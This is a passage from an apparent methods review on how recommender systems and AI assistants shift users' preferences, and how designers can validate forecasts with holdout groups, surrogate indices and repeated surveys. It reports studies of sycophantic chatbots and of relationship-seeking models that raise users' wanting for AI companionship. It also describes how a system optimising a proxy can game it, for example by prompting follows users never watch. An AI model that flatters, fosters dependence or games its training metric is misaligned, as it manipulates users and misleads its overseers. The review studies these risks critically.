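Two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* illustrate the problem. The analysis covers 944 people who recalled an emotional experience, said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant, and were then randomly assigned to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. Afterwards, they chose either an AI or a human stranger for their next conversation. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The paper concludes that talking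 to an AI made people more willing to choose one again.

The counts of people's initial choices suggest a different emphasis:

| Assigned partner | Chose AI before | Chose AI after |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Most of the gap opened because people who talked to a human became less interested in an AI. The wording of the question changed slightly between the two occasions, which may explain some of the shift. Without a third group that talked to nobody, the experiment cannot show how much each kind of conversation changed people's preferences. A model that used the human conversation as its baseline would attribute the whole 24.6-point gap to the AI.

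#### A month with ChatGPT

In the same paper's longer study, run with OpenAI, people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could pick both an AI and a human.

| Assigned topic | AI, day 1 | AI, day 28 | Human, day 1 | Human, day 28 |
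|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Overall, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Every group used ChatGPT, so the study doesn't show how these preferences would have changed without it. The non-personal group can still help separate the effect of personal conversations from the effect of simply using ChatGPT every day, because its members answered the same questions and used the same product over the same month.

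That comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the groups already differed on the first day (31.6% versus 20.2%). If the groups were about equal in size, a gap that large would arise by chance in roughly one in a thousand trials. Dropout and exclusions may have caused it. The study enrolled 2,539 people but analysed only 981, after excluding those who missed too many daily tasks or surveys, and people who dislike confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to give up when that was their daily task. The analysis adjusts for participants' initial preference for AI, but that would not correct for every difference between people who stayed and people who left. A model's forecast for everyone who enrolled could therefore be correct and still differ from the study's result.

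The study also measured only stated preferences. It did not record whom participants turned to when they next had a personal problem, which the paper lists among its limitations. Someone may tick "chatbot" because a month of practice has made it familiar, but still phone a friend when they have a problem.

#### Liking less and wanting more

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied an AI model's relationship-seeking behaviour, which includes simulated emotion, talk about itself and expressions of care for the user. They did this by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity at five strengths from −1 to +1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged and negative values make it more formal and distant. The trial enrolled 2,028 British adults for a conversation of five to ten minutes every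 weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 reached the final session.

People at first found relationship-seeking models more engaging by 11 points on a 100-point scale, an advantage that shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. Yet at the end of the month, people who had used these models reported stronger intentions to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points (interval 3.2 to 8.5). They were also sadder when each week's conversations ended.

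Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "liking" from "wanting", a distinction that psychologists use in research on addiction. A model that represents a person's preference for something as a single number can't easily capture this separation. In the 2022 model by Carroll and colleagues, the same value determines how much users enjoy an item and how likely they are to pick it. Such a model would show a fading preference for relationship-seeking AI if it were fitted to the ratings, but a growing one if it were fitted to people's intentions. The designer has to decide whether the model describes liking or wanting before testing it, because otherwise almost any result could count as a success.

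The comparison group in these figures used the relationship-avoiding models, and its ratings of them rose by 0.19 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17. Roughly half of the narrowing from 11 points to 4 therefore came from people liking the relationship-avoiding models more over time. An unmodified model would be a more natural baseline, and one of the five groups used one. Kirk and colleagues focused on the altered models partly because users could easily prompt the unmodified one to change its manner.

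Participants could also act on their attachment by spending some extra time to say goodbye to the AI. In the month-long trial, 44% did so, but the rate did not differ significantly between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models. People who said goodbye had reported much more sadness, so stated attachment and behaviour agreed in that respect. But a model trained only on the goodbyes would have missed most of the difference found in the surveys.

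A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session, and about 87% of them returned a month later to answer the question about future companionship. Those who had talked to a relationship-seeking model scored 1.3 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero, so any effect of one conversation was small or had faded. Participants in the longer trial answered at their last session, so nobody knows whether their 5.8-point difference lasted through a month without the AI. People were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so the contrast between one session and twenty is only suggestive.

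#### Asking about the chatbot or about the person

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic AI that affirmed their views, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations with it about personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship.

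Each week, people rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. Ratings for friends and family stayed higher, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. This difference appeared early and persisted.

This difference may reflect the chatbots themselves rather than a change in preference. The weekly question was about the particular chatbot each person was using, so the two groups were rating different products. In the notation of Carroll and colleagues, where an item's value is *u* · *x*, the item *x* differed between the groups, so their ratings would differ even if everyone's preferences *u* had stayed the same. If people simply found one product better, we would expect the difference to appear early and then hold steady. Google's experiments on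 ads dealt with the same problem by giving both groups the same product at the end. Here, the researchers could have finished by giving everyone the neutral chatbot and asking how inclined they were to take its advice. The studies of ChatGPT and relationship-seeking AI largely avoid the problem because their questions were about AI in general.

People who used the sycophantic AI were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with others. Neither group was rating a chatbot here, so the difference is probably in the people themselves. But satisfaction is not a preference, and Ibrahim and colleagues had registered this measure as exploratory.

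Their trial is the only one of the three long studies of assistants with a randomised group that had no assigned AI. But that group answered only the first and last surveys and had no assigned chatbot to rate each week, so it cannot supply a baseline for the measure of advice-seeking. Its members were also free to use ChatGPT or any other assistant between the surveys, so the group represents ordinary life in 2026 more than life without AI. In the first survey, everyone answered a question about how inclined they were to seek advice from "an AI chatbot" in general. Repeating that question in all four groups after three weeks would have produced an estimate of natural change in the group without an assigned AI, and of the induced shift in each of the others.

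## Short-term measures used in place of long-term outcomes

The three long trials of AI assistants each ended within a month, and the longest of the feed experiments ended within six months. A designer whose model forecasts preference change over a year would like to know much sooner if the forecast is wrong. Online platforms have the same problem with revenue and retention. They usually run a short experiment and rely on a proxy metric, a short-term measure thought to be informative about a long-term outcome. For example, clicks in the first two weeks might help predict how many people will still use an app in a year.

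For Nora's platform, the long-term outcome would be users' average liking for politics in December. If measurements from late January could predict it reliably, the designer could test a year-long forecast in a few weeks.

### Combining proxies into an index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several proxies into a single prediction of the long-term outcome. The method uses older records, which contain the proxies and the long-term outcome but not the treatment, and a new, short experiment, which contains the treatment and the proxies but not yet the long-term outcome.

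The researcher starts with the older records and fits the outcome, *Y*, to the proxies, *S*, and to background facts about each person, *X*:

μ(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*].

The surrogate index is the average long-term outcome among people with short-term proxies *s* and background *x*. The researcher computes this index for everyone in the experiment. If the experiment assigned people at random, the estimated long-term effect is the treated group's average index minus the control group's.

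In the simplest version, each proxy has a fixed weight. Suppose that in past records, each extra percentage point of early clicks on politics is associated with a 0.005 higher liking for politics in December, and each political channel a user follows with a 0.02 higher liking. In a two-week experiment, the deployed system raises politics clicks by 12 percentage points and the number of political channels followed by one per user. The index predicts that the system will raise liking for politics in December by 12 × 0.005 + 1 × 0.02, or 0.08.

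The estimate is correct only under strong assumptions. The experiment must be free of confounding, which random assignment guarantees. Surrogacy must also hold, which means that once a researcher knows someone's proxies and background, also knowing their treatment would not improve the prediction of their outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed this criterion for medicine and called it "rather restrictive". It normally requires that the treatment affects the outcome only by changing the proxies (full mediation), and that no hidden trait affects both the proxies and the outcome. For example, if people with more free time click more and also stay longer, clicks will predict staying even if extra clicks don't make anyone stay.

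The remaining assumption, called comparability or transportability, is that people with the same proxy values and background have the same average outcome in the older records as in the new experiment. Athey and colleagues say that researchers rarely discuss this assumption, although any use of past data to interpret a proxy relies on it.

They also prove that the two datasets can never contradict these assumptions, because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome. Researchers using them can only try to choose good proxies. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that has learned from informative adverts that people who click are likely to buy. If the company then tests a clickbait advert, clicks will rise without increasing purchases. Adding time spent on the company's website to the index would reduce the error, since people who fell for clickbait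 tend to leave quickly.

### Nine years of employment from eighteen months of data

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a trial whose long-term result was already known. In the late 1980s, a Californian job-assistance programme called GAIN randomly assigned welfare recipients to extra help or to a control group, and researchers tracked their employment for nine years. In Riverside County, 4,405 people were in the programme group and 1,040 in the control group. Over the nine years, the programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

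Athey and colleagues set the long-term Riverside data aside and tried to estimate that figure from the early results. They fitted the index to records of 13,725 people from three other parts of California, using employment, earnings and welfare receipt as proxies. For comparison, they also tried assuming that the average effect so far would last.

| Data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
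|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| First 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| First 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| First 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| **True nine-year effect** | **6.4 points** | **6.4 points** |

With eighteen months of data, the index came very close to the true effect. The simple assumption gave nearly twice that effect, because the programme's benefits faded over time.

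The test was easier than it looks, though, because the nine-year average includes the first eighteen months, which the researchers could measure directly. Those months contributed 11.7 × 18/108, or about 2, of the 6.4 points.

Athey and colleagues had the full data, so they could also check the assumptions. Surrogacy looked reasonable with eighteen months of proxies, because knowing whether someone had been in the programme changed their predicted employment by only 0.4 points, compared with 5.2 points when only three months of proxies were used. Comparability failed, because people in Riverside worked slightly less in the long run than people elsewhere with the same proxies and background, and the difference was too large to attribute to chance. The index was accurate anyway, which is encouraging, but a researcher without the nine-year data would not have known this.

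Without the surrogacy assumption, the eighteen-month data were consistent with any nine-year effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Nearly all the precision of the 6.1-point estimate therefore came from that assumption.

In a broader test, Bernard, Lee and Wang compared surrogate estimates with long-term results from nine randomised trials in development economics (*Estimating long term treatment effects without long term outcome data*). The surrogate estimates were more precise than the experimental ones, but biased.

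### When the proxy improves and the outcome gets worse

In the 1980s, doctors knew that patients with irregular heart rhythms were more likely to die of heart disease. A drug won approval because it reduced these rhythms, but later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death (*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*). In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, or proxy, but worsens the long-term outcome it stands for. They also showed that several established criteria for a good surrogate do not rule out the paradox.

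The same thing can happen on a video platform. Suppose a new ranking rule adds 2 points of clicks, and past data link each point to a 0.5-point rise in satisfaction six months later. The index predicts a gain of 2 × 0.5, or 1 point. But the rule adds clicks by favouring misleading titles, and repeated exposure to these titles lowers satisfaction by 1.5 points, however much people click. The true effect is 1 − 1.5, or −0.5 points. A larger experiment would make the platform more confident in the predicted gain without correcting the error.

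VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, proved that the paradox requires at least one of three faults. The first is a direct effect of the treatment on the outcome that opposes its effect through the proxy, as in this example. The second is confounding between the proxy and the outcome. The third, which can occur without the other two, is that the treatment improves the proxy for people who gain nothing from the improvement.

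Suppose half of users get no satisfaction from an extra click, while the other half get 1 point from each. On average a click is worth 0.5 points, as before. A new rule adds 6 clicks for each user in the first half and removes 2 for each user in the second, so average clicks again rise by 2 and the index again predicts a gain of 1. But users in the first half gain nothing and those in the second lose 2 points each, so average satisfaction falls by 1. If the platform knew which users were in each half, it could avoid this mistake by fitting a separate weight for each group.

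Designers who suspect a direct effect can report a range for the long-term effect. In the example of the misleading titles, a designer who could argue that any direct effect was at most 1.5 points in either direction would report a long-term effect between −0.5 and +2.5 points. Athey and colleagues derive general bounds of this kind. They also show that if surrogacy fails and nothing limits the size of the outcome or the direct effect, the data are consistent with a long-term effect of any size.

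### Two-week decisions at Netflix

The best-known evidence in favour of proxies comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 1,098 new versions of the company's personalisation algorithms from 200 experiments. They used the first 14 days of a metric to predict its average over 63 days. If Netflix launched only versions with a significant positive effect, the prediction and the full data would have led to the same decision about 95% of the time.

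That figure overstates how much the proxy contributed, because most versions were not worth launching. Zhang and colleagues also report that, judged by the two-month data, 79% of the versions the index selected were worth launching, and that the index selected 65% of all the versions worth launching. The three percentages imply roughly these results per 1,000 versions.

| | Launch after two months | Don't launch after two months |
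|---|---|---|
| **Launch after two weeks** | 62 | 17 |
| **Don't launch after two weeks** | 34 | 887 |

A policy of never launching would have matched the two-month decision about 90% of the time. The 63-day average also includes the 14 days used to predict it, which are 22% of the period.

Zhang and colleagues reasonably argue that the method is still good for business. None of the mistaken launches involved a version that was significantly harmful over two months. The index would miss about a third of the good versions, but two-week experiments would let Netflix test up to four times as many. But a designer measuring how far one deployed system has shifted people's preferences can't make up for an error by testing more systems. The designer also needs to know the size of the effect, while a launch decision depends mainly on its sign.

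### Twenty-one months of adverts at Pandora

Pandora's advertising experiment shows how far a short-term estimate can be from the long-term effect. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how almost 35 million listeners were randomly assigned to different amounts of advertising between 2014 and 2016. The heaviest schedule produced 84% more adverts per hour than the lightest. At first, 1% more advertising reduced listening by about 0.02%. The effect grew for 12 to 15 months and then levelled off, and by the end of the experiment it was 0.07%. An experiment of a month or two would have underestimated the long-run effect by a factor of about three.

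Pandora could now multiply its short-term results by three, but it knows the factor only because it ran the long experiment. Other outcomes may need a different factor. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, in which the effect on listening took over a year to settle while the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months.

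Goli and colleagues also tried to estimate the long-run effect without the experiment, by comparing 18 million control-group listeners who happened to hear different amounts of advertising.

| Method | Estimated effect of one more advert per hour on listening time |
|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | −2.1% |
| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% |
| Comparison adjusted for age, postcode and past behaviour | −6.3% |
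| Comparison based on advertisers' demand for different ages and regions | −11.5% |

Each refinement made the estimate worse. One likely reason is that Pandora limits how often a person hears the same advert. People who listen for many hours use up the available adverts and then hear fewer per hour, so light advertising is partly a result of heavy listening as well as a cause of it. The observational estimate even implied that more advertising reduced paid subscriptions, whereas the experiment found that it increased them.

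Goli and colleagues estimated the effect of advertising, not the link between a proxy and an outcome, so their results don't directly test a surrogate index. But researchers usually estimate the weights in an index from the same kind of observational data, and the results suggest that adding more background variables won't necessarily remove the confounding.

### What practitioners recommend

The August 2026 workshop paper by Sigerson and colleagues favours simple proxies. Participants from the platforms found it hard to improve on an autosurrogate, the short-term version of the long-term outcome, such as using this week's visits to predict visits in six months. They were wary of elaborate indices because a team needs to know why an index moved before it can trust or act on it. They also warned that an index's margin of error can understate its uncertainty, because it covers sampling noise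 but not hidden confounding.

This advice partly reflects the fact that the platforms, like Netflix, mostly judge a proxy by whether it leads to the same decision as the long-term outcome. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that this may be an easier standard than getting the size of the effect right. They also list cases in which an autosurrogate does poorly, including rare events (such as travel bookings) and new products unlike anything in the past data.

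Participants thought that published accounts exaggerate how often effects change sign, because reversals make better stories. Microsoft's researchers looked for an experiment whose effect was significant in one direction and later became significant in the other, and found none. The reversals that do occur are mostly in a few areas, including pricing, aggressive attempts to make money from online game players, and changes to the quality or relevance of content.

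The quality cases matter most for preferences. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse, people at first put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. When YouTube demoted videos it considered trashy, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had overtaken the comparison group's after three months. In Facebook's integrity holdout, extra clickbait first raised activity and later lowered it. In these cases, early behaviour was a poor guide to how people would behave once they had more experience of the product. A system that manipulates its users might well produce the same kind of gap between early and later behaviour, so the general rarity of reversals should not do much to reassure a designer who is looking for manipulation.

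Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a platform cannot validate a surrogate index without running some long experiments. Even a few help, because each one shows whether the index would have predicted the result. However, they generally agree that an index works only for experiments like those used to build it. An index built from tests of notifications could be badly misleading about a new ranking algorithm, and it can go out of date as the notifications change.

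### Learning from many experiments at once

A platform with enough long experiments can learn from them directly how short-term effects relate to long-term ones. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) and *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) use this approach to account for hidden traits that affect both the short-term proxy and the long-term outcome. The 2024 paper warns that ignoring these traits makes surrogate estimates too large, and that the true effect on retention may even be negative while engagement rises. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) also accounts for hidden traits while keeping the idea of an index.

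Sigerson and colleagues explain that fitting a line to the short-term and long-term effects of many experiments can give the wrong relationship, because both effects are measured on the same users. If one experiment's treated group happens to contain slightly keener users, they will click more than the control group both at two weeks and at a year, so both effects will look positive even if the treatment did nothing. Over many experiments with small true effects, these chance differences can produce a convincing line even if the true short-term and long-term effects are unrelated. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves and take the short-term effect from one half and the long-term effect from the other, so that the same chance differences don't affect both.

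*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, October 2026) presents a new version of the pooling approach, using 196 experiments from the delivery company DoorDash. The method treats each past experiment's effect on a given metric as one data point. For a new experiment, it finds the past ones whose effects developed most similarly over the first 20 days and uses them to predict the effect on day 55. It improved on competing methods in tests on the DoorDash data. The method assumes that the new experiment comes from the same general population of experiments as the old ones. It doesn't require surrogacy, the assumption that treated and untreated users with the same early behaviour will go on to behave alike.

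However, the platform needs at least as many past experiments as there are short-term measures in the regression, and usually many more. No platform is known to have even a dozen year-long experiments that surveyed people's preferences, let alone 196. DoorDash's 55 days is also a short time for tastes to change.

#### Treatments that never stop

An ordinary surrogate index suits a treatment that ends, such as a training course. A recommender carries on influencing people after the short experiment is over, which violates surrogacy. The error can be enormous. Suppose the system adds 0.05 to users' liking for politics each month, and 80% of any existing difference from the baseline group carries over to the next month. After one month the difference is 0.05. After twelve it is

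0.05 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹¹) ≈ 0.23.

Now suppose a designer builds an index from past users who all had the same feed. In their records, any difference in liking after one month shrinks by a fifth each month afterwards. The index predicts that the 0.05 difference at one month will shrink to 0.05 × 0.8¹¹, or about 0.004, by the end of the year. That prediction assumes exposure stops after the first month, so it understates the effect of a full year's exposure by a factor of more than fifty.

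Some methods allow for this by predicting in stages. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) uses the proxies in one interval to predict those in the next, and repeats this step until a surrogate index can predict the outcome in the last interval. Hartog and colleagues describe a related approach by Tran and colleagues, which assumes that a person's next state depends only on their current one and that the rules of change stay the same. In the example, such a method would estimate the 0.05 and the 80% from the first few months and arrive at 0.23.

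This is hardly an independent check for a designer, though, because a rule that predicts each month's preferences from last month's preferences and the current policy is itself a preference-dynamics model. Using one such model to validate another tests only whether the two agree, and both could be wrong in the same way if people change for reasons that don't show up in the first few months. The tastes of Ungruh and colleagues' simulated teenagers moved further from those of real teenagers each year, which shows the risk of extending such rules too far.

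### When the long-term outcome is a preference

Netflix, Pandora and DoorDash could check their proxies because they eventually recorded the outcomes. Pandora, for example, recorded how many hours people listened in the final month. The designer can't directly record how much Nora likes politics in December, and has to measure it with a survey, whose answers contain their own errors, or infer it from her clicks with a choice model.

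If the designer uses clicks as the target, a useless proxy can pass its test. Suppose the app starts playing political videos automatically, which raises politics viewing by 10 points in both January and December without changing what anyone likes. The January increase predicts the December increase perfectly. If the choice model treats the extra viewing as extra liking, the index will show an induced shift that never happened, and the December data will appear to confirm it. A survey that didn't depend on what the app happened to play would be a better target, despite its errors.

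The designer also needs to know how preferences change under the baseline policy, which is a harder problem because most platforms' records come from people who used the deployed system. When a user clicks on politics in January, that system shows more politics, which may strengthen the user's taste for it. A random feed, used as the baseline, doesn't respond to clicks. An early click could therefore predict a large increase in liking under the system and a small one under the baseline. Comparability then fails, and the designer can't adjust for this because the response to clicks is one of the main differences between the two policies.

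To build an index for the baseline, the platform would have to follow a holdout group for a full year at least once, surveying its members in January, a few weeks later, and in December. If the early answers predicted the December ones well, the platform could use the next year's early answers to check that year's forecast by February. A mismatch would be early evidence that the model was wrong about average natural change. A match would be weaker evidence that it was right, because an event with no equivalent the year before, such as an election, might still change people's preferences in the autumn.

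The few trials that have measured stated preferences more than once give no simple rule for predicting later results from early ones. The shift in *Deflecting the Value Compass* later faded, so the early measure greatly overstated the lasting effect. Pandora's early measure greatly understated its lasting effect. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, liking and wanting diverged, so early liking would have been a poor proxy for later wanting.

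### What happens when a system optimises the proxy

A proxy that has passed every test can still fail once someone tries to raise its value. A participant in the workshop gave the example of a platform whose past experiments show that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60. A team that wants a better day-7 figure could send everyone a notification every seven days. The notification would raise the figure by getting people to open the app on day 7, but the figure would no longer predict day-60 engagement as it did before. Sigerson and colleagues call this metric gaming.

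The risk is greater when the proxy becomes part of an AI system's objective, because training searches through many policies for any that raise the score. If a designer finds that users who follow many cooking channels in January still like cooking in December, they might treat the number of channels people follow as a sign of stable tastes and reward the system for increasing it. The system may then learn to prompt people to follow channels they will never watch. The proxy would rise while tastes changed as fast as before. This could happen without anyone intending it, even if the original link between followed channels and stable tastes was causal, because the prompts bypass whatever connected the two.

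The penalty for induced shifts that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 carries a similar risk, because it depends on a model's estimate rather than people's actual preferences. A policy trained against the estimate may learn behaviour that the model scores wrongly. Validation on data collected before training can't detect this, because the policy that exploits the error didn't exist yet. It would be safer to reserve some measures for audits, outside the training objective, and to continue surveying a holdout group and a sample of ordinary users for as long as the system is in use.

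## Repeated preference surveys, and how asking changes the answers

The most direct way to learn what holdout users prefer is to ask them, and modeling change requires asking the same people at least twice. Suppose they rate their interest in politics at 48 out of 100 in January and 50 in December. The platform can't assume that this two-point rise is natural change, because answers often change even when preferences don't. People answer inconsistently, an earlier survey can affect what they later say or do, and a score of 50 can come to mean something different to them.

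### Noise that looks like change

If the platform repeats the January question a week later, few people's tastes will have changed, but many people will give a slightly different number. The correlation between the two sets of answers is the question's test-retest reliability. A reliability of 1 means everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 means the first answers did not help predict the second.

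Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, tested how consistent preferences were over minutes. Students ranked fifteen art prints, made some unrelated choices and ranked the prints again. Each person's two rankings correlated at 0.86 on average. But none of the 40 people in this group produced the same ranking twice, and nine reversed the order of the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth.

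Noise in survey answers makes individual change hard to detect. Suppose answers have a standard deviation of 20 points and a reliability of 0.7. Noise then accounts for 30% of the variance, or 0.3 × 20² = 120. The difference between two answers contains the noise of both, so even among people whose preferences haven't changed, it has a standard deviation of √(2 × 120), or about 15.5 points. If Nora's answer goes from 40 to 55, nobody can tell from those two answers whether her taste has changed. In the average change across a holdout group of 8,700 people, the same noise has a standard deviation of less than 0.2 points.

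A more systematic error appears when the designer sorts people by their January answers. Someone who scores 80 when the average is 50 probably likes politics more than most people do, but probably also happened to answer high that day. If nobody's preferences change, that person's expected second score is

mean + reliability × (first score − mean) = 50 + 0.7 × (80 − 50) = 71.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If a designer tested the model separately on people who rated politics highly in January, their interest would appear to fall by 9 points, while the interest of people who started at 20 would appear to rise by 9. This is easy to mistake for hedonic adaptation, in which feelings actually return to a baseline. A model trained on such data could learn that strong tastes fade naturally, and could then pass a test on new data with the same noise.

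The platform can avoid this by surveying people twice in January, using the first answers to sort them and measuring change from the second. The fans' starting point is then 71 instead of 80.

The extra survey also helps separate noise from real change over the year. If preferences stay the same for a week and the noise in each answer is independent, the correlation between January and December answers equals the reliability times the correlation between people's real preferences at those dates. With a reliability of 0.7 and an observed correlation of 0.56, the correlation between real preferences is 0.56 / 0.7, or 0.8. A designer who mistook 0.56 for the correlation between real preferences would greatly overestimate how much people's preferences change relative to one another over the year.

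It is hard to confirm that preferences stay stable even briefly. Chen and Risen argue that their participants' inconsistency was at least partly noise, because the first ranking still helped to predict a later choice between the two prints after controlling for the second. Their counts give little support for this. The later choice matched the second ranking for 28 of the 31 people who ranked the prints in the same order both times, and for eight of the nine whose rankings conflicted. If the first ranking had added information, the people with conflicting rankings should have gone against their second ranking more often than the others did. Nine people are too few to settle the matter, so some of the inconsistency may have been real changes of mind.

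### The free-choice dispute

For half a century, psychologists relied on an experiment in which noise could be mistaken for preference change. In 1956, Jack Brehm had people rate several items, choose between two that they had rated similarly, and then rate the items again. The chosen item's rating tended to rise and the rejected item's to fall, which psychologists call spreading. Many attributed it to cognitive dissonance, reasoning that people feel uncomfortable about having turned down something attractive and relieve that discomfort by changing what they like.

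Chen and Risen showed that spreading can occur when nobody's preferences change. Suppose 100 people each rate two prints a 7. The ratings are imperfect, and half of these people actually prefer print A by one point while the other half prefer print B by one point. Everyone chooses the print they prefer. When they rate the prints again, the chosen print comes out one point ahead on average, because the experimenter now knows from the choice which print each person preferred all along.

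In the general version, print *i* starts *D* points above print *j*. The experimenter measures how far the chosen print moves ahead of the rejected one:

- if the person chooses *i*, the spread is (second rating of *i* − second rating of *j*) − *D*;
- if the person chooses *j*, the spread is (second rating of *j* − second rating of *i*) + *D*.

Chen and Risen assume that ratings are right on average but imperfect, and that choices follow preferences more often than not. People who choose *i* therefore tend to like it more, relative to *j*, than people who choose *j* do. If the average gap in the second ratings is still *D*, the gap must average more than *D* among people who chose *i* and less than *D* among people who chose *j*. Both expressions are then positive on average.

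The proof wrongly claims that the average gap stays at *D*, as Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015) point out in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*. Regression to the mean shrinks the gap. In their example, one item's true rating lies between 1 and 3, the other's lies between 2 and 4, and people's answers are never more than one point off. If someone rates the items 0 and 5, the true ratings must be 1 and 4, so the expected gap next time is 3 instead of 5. They show that fixed preferences can produce negative spreading, but also prove that spreading is positive when the two items start with equal ratings, a case that is especially prominent in this research. They agree that psychologists should stop using the original design.

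To measure how much of the spreading comes from choosing, Chen and Risen had people choose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth, some before the second ranking and others after it. For those who chose afterwards, the choice could not have changed the second ranking, because they had not yet chosen and did not know they would be asked to.

| Average spread, in ranks | Choice before second ranking | Choice after second ranking |
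|---|---|---|
| 80 people, who made twelve choices and received one chosen poster | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| 100 people, who knew they would receive the print they chose | 1.94 | 0.94 |

The difference between the two orders could easily have arisen by chance in the first experiment and was marginally significant in the second (*p* = 0.06). In both, much of what the traditional design would have counted as preference change appeared before the choice.

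Later work with corrected designs suggests that choosing does change preferences, but less than psychologists had thought. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, combined four corrected studies and found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations (95% interval 0.10 to 0.42), compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis that had not allowed for the problem. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants. They found an effect of 0.40 (0.32 to 0.49) and no sign that publication bias explained it.

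In a large preregistered experiment, *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) found no effect of choosing a lottery on later preferences for it. The researchers offered people a lottery alongside another that was obviously better or obviously worse, and paid them according to their choices. This let the researchers decide at random who would choose the first lottery and who would reject it. People then made eight choices, each between one of these original lotteries and a new one. Those who had chosen the original lotteries picked them an average of 6.05 times out of eight, and those who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times.

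The two findings are compatible. The first choices in the lottery experiment involved no trade-off, so people had nothing to feel uneasy about, and the lotteries had stated odds and prizes. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which choices changed preferences mostly when the preferences were already weak or uncertain. A half-formed taste for political videos seems closer to a taste in art prints than to a preference between two sums of money.

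A platform would repeat the original mistake if it surveyed users in January, logged their clicks, surveyed them again, and credited the videos with any rise in liking among people who had clicked on politics. Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids the mistake because chance, rather than the users' own choices, determines who is in each group. The real effect of choosing also matters to the designer. People choose what to watch even in a random feed, so some natural change probably comes from choosing, and a model in which preferences respond only to what people see would leave out that change.

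### When a survey changes the people who take it

Morwitz and colleagues (1993) found in *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior* that asking people about their plans to buy a car or a computer could change whether they bought one. A single question raised the later purchase rate, but repeated questions made people with low intentions less likely to buy. Both effects were weaker among people who had experience with the product. Fitzsimons and Morwitz (1996) found in *The effect of measuring intent on brand-level purchase behavior* that such questions made car owners more likely to buy their current brand again.

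Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect. Survey researchers use the broader term panel conditioning for any change in people's answers or behaviour caused by earlier surveys. This includes cases where only the answers change, as when someone remembers what they said last time and repeats it to be consistent. The findings on cars and computers suggest two ways a panel could mislead a designer. Surveyed users might stick to their existing tastes more than other users, which would make natural change look smaller than it is. Or keen users might become keener and reluctant ones more reluctant, which would widen the spread of preferences without changing the average.

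Surveying people can also make what they do match what they say more closely. A MarketingProfs research summary covers three studies of an online grocer's customers, car buyers and computer buyers. The correlation between predicted intentions and purchases was 58% greater among surveyed consumers than among similar unsurveyed consumers. A choice model fitted to a survey panel could therefore overstate how closely other users' choices follow their preferences.

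Estimates of the question-behaviour effect have shrunk as the evidence has improved. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, averaged 116 published tests and found an effect of 0.24 standard deviations. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, looked only at randomised trials with health outcomes and found an effect of 0.06 standard deviations (0.02 to 0.09) across 43 trials with more than 104,000 people.

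| Trials in the review by Miles and colleagues | Number | Effect, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.09 |
| Not preregistered | 37 | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.13 |
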